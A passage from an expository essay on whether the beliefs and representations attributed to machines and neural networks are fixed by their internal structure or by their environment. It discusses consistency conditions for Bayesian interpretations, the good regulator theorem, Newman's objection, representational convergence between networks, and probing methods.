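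This makes the test somewhat demanding, because a machine can pass it nontrivially only if some transitions are impossible for that machine. It also makes the result depend on how the analyst describes the machine. A computer program may be deterministic, while the chip that runs it has a minute chance of flipping any of its bits. If the analyst counts those flips as possible transitions, only trivial interpretations remain.

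The condition doesn't constrain the next belief when the attributed belief gives an input a probability of zero, because both sides of the equation are then zero. Virgo and colleagues call such inputs subjectively impossible and illustrate them with a machine that has three states: undecided, certain of A, and certain of B. According to its model, the input directly reveals whether A or B is the case. If the machine is certain of A and receives evidence of B, it can jump to any state at random and the interpretation still satisfies the condition. They compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

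### One counter, many beliefs

Another of their machines stores a single whole number, d. It adds one when a coin lands heads and subtracts one when the coin lands tails, so d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose the analyst's hypothesis is that the coin lands heads either with probability p or with probability 1 − p, where p is more than a half, and that both are equally likely at the outset. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of p by p/(1 − p), and each tail divides them by the same number. Heads and tails cancel, so the odds depend only on d:

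odds = (p / (1 − p))^d

An interpretation map that assigns these odds to state d satisfies the consistency condition exactly.

Virgo and colleagues set p at 0.75, which makes the odds 27 to 1 when d is 3. But the machine doesn't contain the value of p. If p is 0.6, the same state is a 77% belief that the coin favours heads, and if p is 0.9, it is a 99.9% belief. Every p between a half and 1 passes the test. Examining the counter more closely wouldn't determine p, because there is nothing more to find out about how the counter changes.

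Giving the machine more memory doesn't remove the ambiguity. A further machine in the same paper counts heads and tails separately, and an analyst can read it as estimating a bias that might be anything from 0 to 1. But the two counts determine their difference, so this machine also inherits the counter's interpretations. Suppose it has recorded 13 heads and 10 tails:

| What the analyst supposes about the coin | Belief attributed to the machine |
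|---|---|
| Any bias was equally likely at the start | The next toss has a 56% chance of heads |
| It lands heads 60% or 40% of the time | 77% that it is the 60% coin |
| It lands heads 75% or 25% of the time | 96% that it is the 75% coin |
| It lands heads 90% or 10% of the time | 99.9% that it is the 90% coin |

Getting 13 heads in 23 tosses would not normally support the last belief, but the belief follows from Bayes' rule if a reasoner has ruled out every bias except 90% and 10%.

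Even choosing p doesn't establish that the belief is about a coin's bias. The model specifies only how likely heads and tails are under each of the hidden variable's two values. The variable could equally stand for which of two coins a gambler took from his pocket, or for anything else that would produce the same pattern of inputs.

Subjectively impossible inputs allow stranger interpretations. Suppose the analyst's model is that every toss lands heads and that a hidden clock advances by one at each toss. The analyst then interprets state d as certainty that the clock reads d. When the coin lands heads, the clock and the counter both go up by one. When it lands tails, the counter goes down by one, but the model excludes tails, so the definition permits any new belief, including certainty that the clock reads d − 1. The interpretation therefore satisfies the definition, even though it is absurd.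 An analyst can do the same for any deterministic machine by assuming that only one particular input ever arrives and interpreting each state as certainty about a hidden copy of the machine. Virgo and colleagues mention that the definition could be tightened, for example by requiring models on which no input is impossible. That would exclude the clock interpretation but still allow every value of p.

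The theory allows for error, which correlation alone could not. If a coin that favours tails lands heads three times in a row, the counter's belief is inaccurate even though it updated correctly each time. The model itself can also be wrong. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians that treats exact definitions of belief and goal as an open problem, describes a drone whose map wrongly labels a highway as the place to deliver a pizza. But the consistency condition isn't enough to establish that the counter's belief is inaccurate. Someone must also decide that the hidden variable is the bias of this particular coin, and then find out what the bias is.

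Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extended the theory to machines that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a hidden Markov model in which actions can influence the hidden state and earn rewards. An analyst can interpret a machine as an agent if its beliefs update consistently and its actions are the best way to earn the rewards according to those beliefs. Even with actions included, the model need not be true. A machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the hidden state, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

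Actions add evidence, but different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same actions. Suppose the counter bets that the coin favours heads when d is 3 but not when it is 2. This is rational if p is 0.6 and losing costs between 2.25 and about 3.4 times what winning earns, but also if p is 0.9 and losing costs between 81 and 729 times what winning earns. An analyst who doesn't know the stakes can't work out p from the bets, though an agent's choices across many different tasks can reveal more about its model.

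### The good regulator theorem

A machine's success might support a stronger claim about what it believes. It seems that a thermostat must somehow keep track of a room to keep it comfortable. Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved something like this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They used "model" to mean, roughly, a simplified copy whose states correspond to those of the regulated system and change in a corresponding way.

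The paper that introduced the good regulator theorem has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims. The theorem covers only regulators that are both successful and as simple as possible, so it doesn't show that every good regulator is a model. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that the paper has the most misleading title and summary of any mathematical paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the theorem's definition of an internal model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one. Artificial life researchers have also built many simple simulated creatures and robots that perform tasks with no apparent model.

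In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem that applies to every good regulator. They asked when an observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs, and dropped the idea that it is a copy of anything. A belief in this theorem is just a set of states that the environment might be in, with no probabilities attached.

A thermostat illustrates the theorem. Suppose a room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees, rising by one at each step while the heater is on and falling by one while it is off. After each change, a sensor signals "cold" if the temperature is 20 or below and "warm" otherwise. The thermostat turns the heater on when the signal is "cold" and off when it is "warm", so it has two states, on and off.

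The observer first chooses a good set, which contains every combination of thermostat state and temperature that counts as success. Here it could be every combination with a temperature from 19 to 25 degrees. The observer then looks for a regulating set, a non-empty part of the good set that the thermostat and room never leave once they are in it. One such set has only two members, on at 20 degrees and off at 21. With the heater on at 20, the room warms to 21 and the heater goes off. Then the room cools to 20 and the heater comes back on.

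The belief attributed to each thermostat state consists of the temperatures that accompany it in the regulating set. If R is the regulating set, x a state of the thermostat and y a state of the room, the belief map is:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

So "on" is the belief that the temperature is 20, and "off" is the belief that it is 21. These beliefs update consistently. If the room is at 20 and the heater is on, the room will next be at 21, which is what the thermostat believes in its next state, "off".

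Virgo and colleagues prove that this always works. For these beliefs to update consistently, every temperature possible before a step must lead to one that the next belief includes. For the system to stay in R, every pair in R must lead to another pair in R. These requirements are the same because the belief map comes directly from R. A machine is therefore a good regulator of an environment exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment on which its goal is always satisfied.

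The observer could have chosen a different regulating set. The largest one in this example pairs "on" with every temperature from 19 to 24, and "off" with every temperature from 20 to 25. With that set, "on" is only a rough belief about the temperature. The definition allows this because it lets a machine forget information between steps. So one observer can say that the thermostat knows the exact temperature, and another that it knows the temperature only roughly, even though they agree about everything that happens in the room. But no observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is exactly 23, because a heater that is on at 23 soon goes off and later comes back on at 20.

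The model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state, no sensors and no moving parts. It keeps a door open, so by the theorem it believes that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. Nothing that happens to the door can change this belief. A detective, by contrast, forms beliefs from clues and uses them to choose what to do next. Most machines probably fall somewhere between the doorstop and the detective.

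The theorem covers robots that seem to have no model by counting trivial models as models. This is a reasonable way to make the theorem general, but it means that much of Thobani's worry was justified. If even a doorstop has a model, we learn very little from the fact that a machine has one. We would learn more from knowing how much the attributed beliefs vary with the machine's state and how much its success depends on that variation, but the theorem doesn't measure either.

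Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer imposes the model. Anyone can check how the thermostat and the room physically change, but not whether 19 to 25 degrees is good. The observer decides which part of the world to treat as an agent, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set explains how it does it. The environment in the model needn't be the real one. If the thermostat could regulate the water level in some tank, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that tank, even while it is connected to a heater. Still, the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the machine, which is why the interpretation "exactly 23 degrees" fails.

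### What could choose among the interpretations

The consistency condition doesn't refer to the machine's actual environment, but it excludes only some attributions. Many others remain, each with its own hypothetical environment. If there is a fact about which belief the counter has, something other than consistency must determine it. These results therefore give only initial support to the view that content can be determined without the environment.

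In a footnote, Virgo and colleagues leave open that a broader context could settle the matter, for instance if a designer intended one interpretation or evolution selected for it. Intention and selection would bring in the environment in different ways. Suppose an engineer built the counter to distinguish coins that land heads 60% of the time from coins that do so 40% of the time. Then p is 0.6 because the engineer had such coins in mind, even if the counter is only ever used on fair coins. Now suppose nobody had any coins in mind, and the counter came to bet when d reaches 3 through trial and error with real 60% and 40% coins. Then p is 0.6 because the biases of the real coins explain why betting at 3 succeeded. A teleosemanticist such as Shea would take this second approach.

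Neural networks are usually more like the counter that learned by trial and error, since engineers seldom intend a particular unit to have a particular content. If selection determines which interpretation of such a unit is correct, then the environment helps determine the unit's content, even though the consistency condition doesn't involve the environment.

Another approach is to derive the model from the actual environment. The free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does this in the versions that Biehl and Virgo discuss. It interprets a system's internal states as approximate beliefs about what lies outside it, and derives the model behind these beliefs from how the system's surroundings really behave. This leaves much less choice of model, but it also means the model can never be wrong about how the surroundings work, so the theory can't describe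 a drone with a faulty map. Biehl and Virgo prefer to treat a true model as an interesting special case.

Even a complete description of the real environment may leave more than one interpretation. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a classic result in control theory about controllers that cancel out disturbances. Under the usual assumptions, an analyst can interpret such a controller as having beliefs about the source of the disturbances, or about the whole arrangement, including the controller itself. W. M. Wonham, who helped develop the principle, had called the environment in these theories a "convenient fiction" for specifying what the controller has to cope with. Baltieri and colleagues partly agree, since the environment in their interpretation has to satisfy the consistency equation but doesn't have to be real.

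### From exact machines to trained networks

These interpretations require exact Bayesian updating. Biehl and Virgo put approximate inference outside the scope of their definition, and Virgo and colleagues left it to future work, though they expected it to have its own consistency equation. Training rewards a network for good predictions, and it can predict very well without following Bayes' rule exactly. Researchers have found activations in small language models that closely approximate the beliefs of an ideal predictor, but even a close approximation does not meet the requirement of exact updating.

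It can fail badly because any real counter has a largest number it can store. Suppose this one stops at 20, so further heads leave it there, and p is 0.6. At 20, the odds in favour of the 60% coin are about 3,325 to 1. Another head should raise them to about 4,988 to 1, but the counter doesn't move. This small departure from Bayes' rule rules out every non-trivial interpretation based on this pair of coins. If further heads can't change the belief at 20, it must be a certainty, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can change a certainty. So tails can't change the belief either, and every state must carry the same one. The absurd interpretation about the clock still passes if the hidden clock also stops at 20.

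An approximate theory could tolerate small errors, but they can accumulate, so a useful one would have to limit them over whole sequences of inputs, or at least over the likely sequences. When the counter is at its limit of 20, the next head should raise the attributed belief from 99.97% to 99.98%, so missing that head causes only a small error. But after 40 heads and then 20 tails, an ideal reasoner would be 99.97% confident that this is the 60% coin, while the limited counter would be back at 0, which means 50%. An analyst needs information about the environment to know which sequences are likely.

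The 2025 theorem is less fragile because it allows beliefs to lose information. But it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to systems with randomness.

Large networks also raise the opposite problem, that too many interpretations fit. The machine with two counts inherited the interpretations of the counter because its state contained everything the counter stored. A tape recorder that stores the whole sequence of tosses would inherit the interpretations of every deterministic machine that could have processed the same tosses. For any hidden Markov model, an analyst could assign to each recording the belief an ideal reasoner would have after observing those tosses, and the result would be consistent. Yet the recorder has inferred nothing, because all the inference is in the interpretation map.

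This matters for transformers, the networks behind most current language models. As a transformer processes a text, it keeps activations for every earlier word still in its context window, so its complete state is much like a recording of the text. A consistent interpretation of that state would therefore be little evidence that the network has done any of the inference itself. To show that it has, an analyst would have to examine a smaller part of the state or restrict how complicated the interpretation map can be, which the definition does not do.

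## Can relations among internal states fix what they are about?

An analyst who is free to choose any interpretation map can attribute almost any belief to a recording of a system's inputs. The analyst can restrict the choice by requiring the map to preserve relations among the system's states. Suppose an image classifier has a state for each of three kinds of picture, and the first two states are much more similar to each other than to the third. If the pictures show cats, dogs and aeroplanes, the third is presumably the state for aeroplanes. The analyst can conclude this without checking which pictures cause which state.

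This doesn't settle which of the first two states goes with cats. But similarity comes in degrees, and if dogs look slightly more like aeroplanes than cats do, that would settle it. A thousand states form 499,500 pairs, each with its own degree of similarity, so it seems unlikely that two quite different interpretations would fit them all. The proposal is that the relations among a rich system's states match only one domain, in only one way, and so fix what the states are about. Structural correspondence, on which Cummins based content, could then distinguish a state about dogs from one about cats without any facts about causes or history.

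### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. On his view, we can know the pattern of relations among them, but not what the things or the relations are. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

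Two sets have the same structure, in Russell's sense, if one can pair off their members so that a relation holds between members of the first set exactly when another relation holds between their partners. For example, if one draws a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

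However, any set of the right size can have any structure. Among the classifier's three states, the relation of close similarity links only the first and second. We can define a relation among a spoon, Paris and Napoleon that links only the spoon and Paris. If we then pair the first state with the spoon, the second with Paris and the third with Napoleon, the states correspond to these things as exactly as they do to cats, dogs and aeroplanes. More states or finer degrees of similarity make no difference, because we can always assign each pair of objects the same number as the similarity between the matching pair of states. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that, on Russell's view, the only thing left to find out by observation would be how many things there are.

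According to Artiga (2024), philosophers wanted to use the concept of structural representation to identify processes that are hard to explain without representations. But if every set of states corresponds to every set of things of the same size, the concept does not distinguish these processes from any others.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Newman's objection. The first reduces Russell's structural knowledge to knowledge of how many things there are. The second treats it as knowledge of how things are related but not of which things they are, which is far from trivial. The second reading suits neural networks well, because the pattern of similarities among a network's states is a substantial fact about the network but does not determine what the states are about.

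### Which relations count

The relation between the spoon and Paris seems contrived, so an obvious reply is to allow only natural relations. Newman considered a reply of this kind, which excludes "fictitious" relations, those whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. He pointed out that this achieves little. If we name four events a, α, β and γ, then a has a name from a different alphabet than each of the others, which is a trivial but real relation. Similarly, "spoon" and "Paris" have five letters each while "Napoleon" has eight, so the relation of having names of equal length links the right pair.

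We would therefore have to exclude trivial relations as well as fictitious ones. Newman saw no way to do this for the unperceived world, because we would know only what the relations we were comparing link. He concluded that Russell would have to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, something like closeness in space and time.

Unlike Russell's perceiver, someone interpreting a network already knows about cats, dogs and aeroplanes, and knows that an image classifier is more likely to track their shapes than the length of their names. This knowledge restricts which things are candidates and which of their relations matter, so a match between states and things can be informative. But the restriction comes from a description of the environment. One could say instead that some relations are natural whether or not anyone knows it. Content would then depend on which relations the environment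 really contains, so the answer to the determination question would still involve the environment.

Shea's solution is to count only correspondences that the system exploits. His main example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the links among the cells mirror the distances among the places. Before setting off, a rat can activate these cells in sequence and use the sequences to choose a shorter route. The choice relies on the links, and its success depends on the distances, so the correspondence between them helps explain how the rat reaches its goal. The cells stand in many other relations, such as the order in which a neuroscientist recorded them, but the rat's brain doesn't respond to those.

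This is the most convincing reply to Newman because it excludes the spoon and Paris without a general theory of which relations are natural. However, it implies that relations alone do not fix content. Whether a system exploits a correspondence also depends on what later processing does with the states and on what counts as success, which for Shea depends on history or design. For a network, an analyst would have to show not only that similar pictures produce similar activations, but also that later layers respond to the similarity and that this helps the network do its task.

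### Do separate networks share a structure?

If only a few internal structures suit an environment, networks that learn about it separately should end up with similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do, and proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

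To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues measured how similar each network's activations were for every pair of inputs. The similarity of inputs i and j is

K(i, j) = ⟨f(i), f(j)⟩

where f(i) is the list of activations for input i, and the brackets mean multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. Researchers call the whole table of similarities a kernel. Two networks with different numbers of units have comparable kernels, because each table has one row for each input. For their main score, Huh and colleagues found each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and calculated what share of them the networks had in common.

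Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well across many tasks were more alike than weaker ones. To compare vision models with language models, which can't take the same inputs, they used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the gap is noise or a major difference.

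*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can also look alike by chance. Measures that compare whole kernels rise when the activations have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, even if the activations are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score well.

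The team corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture went with a random caption, and recalculating the score many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated networks would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure whose maximum is 1, they rescaled the real score s as

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

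Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, a common measure that compares whole kernels had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in the measure with model size. But the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Chance had never inflated that score much, because two unrelated layers would score only about 0.01 on average with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

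The correction therefore removes much of the evidence that networks converge in their overall geometry, but not the neighbour evidence that Huh and colleagues mainly relied on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by the neighbour score. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) finds some convergence among world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, with limits that depend on the networks' architecture.

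Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are increasingly similar in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between those items. This is a difficulty for the proposal that relations fix content, because exact degrees of similarity were supposed to decide between interpretations that otherwise fit equally well.

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. They imagined a world made up of separate events, in which every event produces exactly one observation of each kind, such as one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same observation. Some networks learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from ones that don't. Under mild conditions, the best kernel for such a network is

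K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

where P(a | b) is the probability of observing a near b, and P(a) is the overall probability of observing a. Because events and observations correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for events, pictures and sentences. Networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from text therefore arrive at the same kernel.

This is a good explanation of why the networks would agree, but it counts against using their structure to determine content. If the kernels for events, pictures and sentences are identical, a network's kernel matches all three equally well, so we can't tell from it which of them the network represents. When the one-to-one assumption fails, as it does if a real dog and a lifelike toy dog produce the same photograph, a network that learns only from photographs can learn only their statistics. A purely structural theory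 would then seem to favour the view that the network represents its data rather than the world.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the view that different networks share a structure, but calls the Platonic interpretation, that their representations converge on a statistical model of reality, "unmotivated". It argues that such a model isn't itself a representation, so representations couldn't converge on it.

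### Matching without paired examples

Huh and colleagues relied on captions that people had paired with pictures. Recovering the pairing from structure alone is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with ten kinds of picture, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes. They averaged a vision model's activations over the pictures of each kind, and a language model's activations over phrases about each kind. They then calculated the distances between the ten averages within each model, and searched all 3,628,800 ways of pairing the two sets for the one that made the distances agree best.

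Random pairing would get 10% right on average, and most models did better. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, did best, reaching 80% on one set of pictures and 100% on another. When the team replaced the averages for known kinds with clusters that an algorithm found among unlabelled pictures, the best accuracy was 51%.

These results are striking for a method that never sees a picture together with its name, but they depend on more than the distances. The team had already chosen the same ten categories for both models. In the larger tests, they also used the correct pairing to select sets of categories that the two models represented similarly. Matching was accurate for many of these sets with up to about 40 categories, and accuracy fell for larger sets.

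Some of the shared structure may not come from learning. In a preliminary test, Schnaus and colleagues found that shuffling the correct pairing of pictures and phrases steadily reduced the agreement between vision and language models, and that the same happened with networks with random weights. This suggests that pictures and phrases have some structure in common before a network learns anything from them.

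Text models are easier to match with one another. Many turn a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for passages with similar meanings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that translates one model's embeddings into another's without using any passage that both models have processed.

The method trains a translator on a million embeddings from each model, all from different passages. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make this difficult. The translator also learns to recover an embedding after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings. Training is unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

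To test the translator, Jha and colleagues checked whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 others. For models with different underlying architectures, the correct embedding was closest for 82% to 100% of passages. Three of the models shared an architecture, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs aren't good evidence for the method. The translator had trained on questions and passages from Wikipedia. On hospital records, its accuracy fell from 99% to 60% for one pair of models and from 84% to 1% for another, although the correct embedding still ranked well above chance on average. The structure that made translation possible was therefore partly specific to the training texts.

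### What a match leaves open

Suppose an analyst had two large collections of embeddings, but neither the models that produced them nor any of the texts. The analyst could still train a translator between the collections and learn which embeddings correspond, but would not learn what any of them are about.

Jha and colleagues could work out the topics of emails from translated embeddings because they could give the second model any words they liked and see which embeddings it produced. Schnaus and colleagues could label a cluster of pictures "cat" because people know what "cat" means. In both cases, one side of the match already had an interpretation, which depended on what people know about the world. Both methods therefore rely indirectly on a model of the environment, through the system that serves as the reference.

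This can still save an analyst a lot of work. Jha and colleagues assumed only that the hidden documents were texts in a known language, such as English. But any mistakes in the first network's interpretation carry over to the second. Two networks trained on photographs of lifelike model dogs could match perfectly, and an analyst who had wrongly labelled the first network's states "real dog" would mislabel the second network's states in the same way.

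Symmetry is a further difficulty because it can leave several matches equally good, as Schnaus and colleagues mention. Suppose a robot has eight internal states for compass directions, and the similarity between two states depends only on how far apart their directions are. The states then form a ring. The ring has eight rotations, each of which can also be flipped, so 16 ways of matching the states to the directions preserve every similarity, and measuring the similarities more precisely would not help to choose between them.

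A little causal information would fix what the states are about. If the analyst learns which state occurs when the robot faces north, only two matches between states and directions remain, and they differ over which states go with east and west. Learning which state occurs when the robot faces east rules out one of them. The structure then determines what the other six states are about, so it greatly reduces how many facts about the environment the analyst needs, but the analyst still needs some.

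### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Newman's objection assumes that any set of things is a candidate for what the states are about. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect few real candidates. He argues that in most physical systems, only a small summary of the details makes any difference far away. In a gas, for example, the exact movements of the molecules soon stop mattering at a distance, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure still matter. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of learning system, including people and neural networks, will learn to use the same summaries.

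If he is right, an analyst could expect a network's states to stand for things like dogs and temperatures, and ignore strange collections such as the spoon, Paris and Napoleon. But the hypothesis is a claim about how the environment is organized, so an analyst who relies on it is using a partial model of the environment.

The main criticism of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that what counts as relevant depends on what a system needs and can detect. A frog and an entomologist need different summaries of the same fly. Wentworth can reply that the environment still limits which summaries are available, and that a system's needs determine only which of these it uses. This is reasonable, but it means the hypothesis provides only a list of candidates for what an internal state is about. The list could include both "fly" and "small dark moving thing", or both "dog" and "shape of a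 dog's head".

The evidence of convergence weakly supports the hypothesis. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text represent some of the same things as alike, but the highest neighbour score that Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, and networks could match in this way without having the same concepts.

### Alignment and error

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that alignment between networks can't solve the disjunction problem, the problem of excluding wrong causes from a state's content. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger. If a second network confuses them in the same way, the two networks can be perfectly aligned whether the state means "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light", because the similarity scores don't depend on which content we assign.

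A defender of structural content could answer that a state's content depends on its position among the other states, whatever triggers it. If a badly lit horse produces a state in the position that belongs to dogs, the horse has caused an error. However, researchers calculate a kernel from the states that a chosen set of inputs produces, and the horse could be among those inputs. The kernel doesn't determine whether the horse is an exception to a good match with dogs or evidence for a match with something broader, so someone has to decide.

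Landau and Keren also cite the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, because larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. But Gröger and colleagues corrected a different problem, inflated similarity between networks, which shuffling the pairs can remove. The disjunction problem would remain even if the networks matched perfectly and none of the match were due to chance.

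Landau and Keren propose asking what a state does for the system, as Shea and other teleosemanticists do. A kernel includes every similarity between activations, whether or not any later layer responds to it, so they recommend studying how the parts of a network use one another's outputs to carry out particular tasks.

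## What do probes and feature labels take from the environment?

Interpretability researchers usually say what a state represents without first adopting a theory of content. Some choose a property, such as being a dog, and look for it in the activations. Others find features first and name them afterwards. Both methods rely on a description of the environment, the first to choose the property and the second to name the features.

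### Training a probe

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a layer of an image classifier represents dogs. The analyst runs the network on several thousand photographs, records the layer's activations for each one, and gives each photograph a label, "dog" or "no dog". A linear probe turns a list of activations into a score:

score = v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ + b

A training procedure adjusts the weights v and the constant b so that the score is positive for photographs labelled "dog" and negative for those labelled "no dog" as often as possible. The network doesn't change. The analyst then tries the probe on new photographs. If it is usually right, the layer contains information about the label that a weighted sum can extract, and v is the direction that carries this information.

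The labels are a partial model of the environment. They list the states the environment can be in and pair each input with the state that supposedly produced it. They leave out how the states produce the inputs, such as how a dog produces an arrangement of pixels.

The analyst supplies the model of the environment, and training a probe can't correct it. If the person who labelled the photographs mistook lifelike model dogs for real ones, the probe could still match every label, and the analyst would report a direction for dogs that responds just as strongly to model dogs. A probe also can't show which of several properties that occur together a direction represents, since probes for "dog" and "dog-shaped" would find nearly the same direction.

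### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who distinguished the world from observation and data, also based a definition of "world model" on probing. They wanted to make precise the common claim that a network contains one.

Let W be the world and α the observation function, which turns a state of the world into data X. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations Z. M is a simplified version of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. There are two routes from W to M. A function φ goes there directly, by describing the world. The other route goes through the network, and ends with a function g that reads M from the activations. The network contains the world model M if the two routes agree:

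φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

For handwritten digits, φ maps the scene of someone drawing a digit to the digit they meant to draw, and g computes a digit from the activations. Because networks make mistakes, Li and colleagues expect the equation to hold only approximately.

Without further limits, every network would contain every sort of world model. We could choose any g, even one that assigned an arbitrary number to each pattern of activations, and then define φ as the result of observing the world, running the network and applying g. The two routes would then agree by definition. A very complicated g causes a similar problem even if φ is a sensible description of the world, because g could do all the computation itself, as the interpretation map did for the tape recorder. The agreement would show only that the data contained enough information about M and that the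 network hadn't destroyed it.

Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ to come from classes of simple functions that the analyst specifies in advance. For g, these could be linear functions or functions that read a single neuron. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because nobody can describe most of the world mathematically. They suggest functions that people can understand, which in practice often means asking people to label things, and they acknowledge that this class is vague. The restriction excludes the arbitrary cases, but it also means that a network that tracked a regularity people cannot describe would not count as having a model of it.

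Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to predict whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best methods of the time. This is how it fits the definition:

| Part of the definition | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|
| World W | The people who wrote the reviews, including their emotions |
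| Observation α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Data X | The text of the reviews |
| Activations Z | The activations of the network's neurons |
| Map g | Reading the activation of one neuron |
| Model M | The writer's sentiment |
| Direct route φ | People's labelling of sentiment |

The last two rows are not quite consistent. The direct route is supposed to start from the world, but someone who labels a review normally sees only its text. If a company paid the writer to praise a product they disliked, the labeller would probably mark the review as positive, and the neuron's value would probably also indicate positive sentiment. The two routes would agree, but both would be wrong about the writer's feelings. Agreement with the labels is therefore better evidence that the neuron tracks the sentiment a text expresses than that it tracks what the writer felt. To tell which it tracks,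 the analyst would need labels from another source, such as interviews with the writers. Radford and colleagues did find that fixing the neuron's value changed the sentiment of the text the network produced, but they also measured that sentiment by having people read the text.

### Was the model already in the data?

Finding M in the activations says little about a network if M was just as easy to find in the data. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function of the input could replace the network and g together. If g is linear, for example, then no linear function h of the input may satisfy

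h(x) = g(f₁(x))

Whether the sentiment neuron passes depends on how we describe the input and which functions we treat as comparable. It seems to pass easily if the input is a string of characters, since g reads one neuron and no single character of a review reveals its sentiment. But if we describe each review by its word counts, a weighted sum of those counts, with positive weights for words like "great" and negative ones for words like "awful", would probably predict sentiment fairly well. Li and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest replacing f₁ with a random function that produces equally long lists of numbers, then testing whether a simple map can still recover M.

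The data a system learns from can already contain a surprisingly sophisticated model. Embeddings of single words have directions that correspond to relations such as that between a country and its capital. These directions can't be credited to the learning program alone, because a table of how often words occur near one another already contains a rough linear model of such relations. People mention a capital together with its country, and neighbouring places together with each other. In the paper that introduced GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, simple linear summaries of the table came close to GloVe's own results.

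The table's size doesn't fully explain this. With enough columns, some weighted sum would fit almost any set of labels, but these summaries used only the few dimensions along which words vary most. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in language models that correspond to the locations of places. Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that the models had learned this geography, in their sense of "learned".

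Another of their examples is a system that changes over time. Suppose it has n variables, and we can measure only one quantity that depends on them. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements are enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. A network that only stored recent measurements could therefore appear to have discovered all the hidden variables.

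The "learned" condition is a sensible way to decide whether to give the network credit for a model, but it doesn't determine what the model is about. A map of Lyon copied from an atlas is still a map of Lyon, even if the person who copied it never explored the city. If the word counts already contained the geography, though, a direction that matches the locations of places also matches a pattern in the text, and the probe's accuracy gives no reason to think the direction represents one rather than the other.

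### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because of what it learned from the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The activations carry much information about which word the model is reading, so a flexible probe could memorize each word's usual part of speech.

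To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that they used for parts of speech. The word kept its tag wherever it appeared. No grammatical property predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

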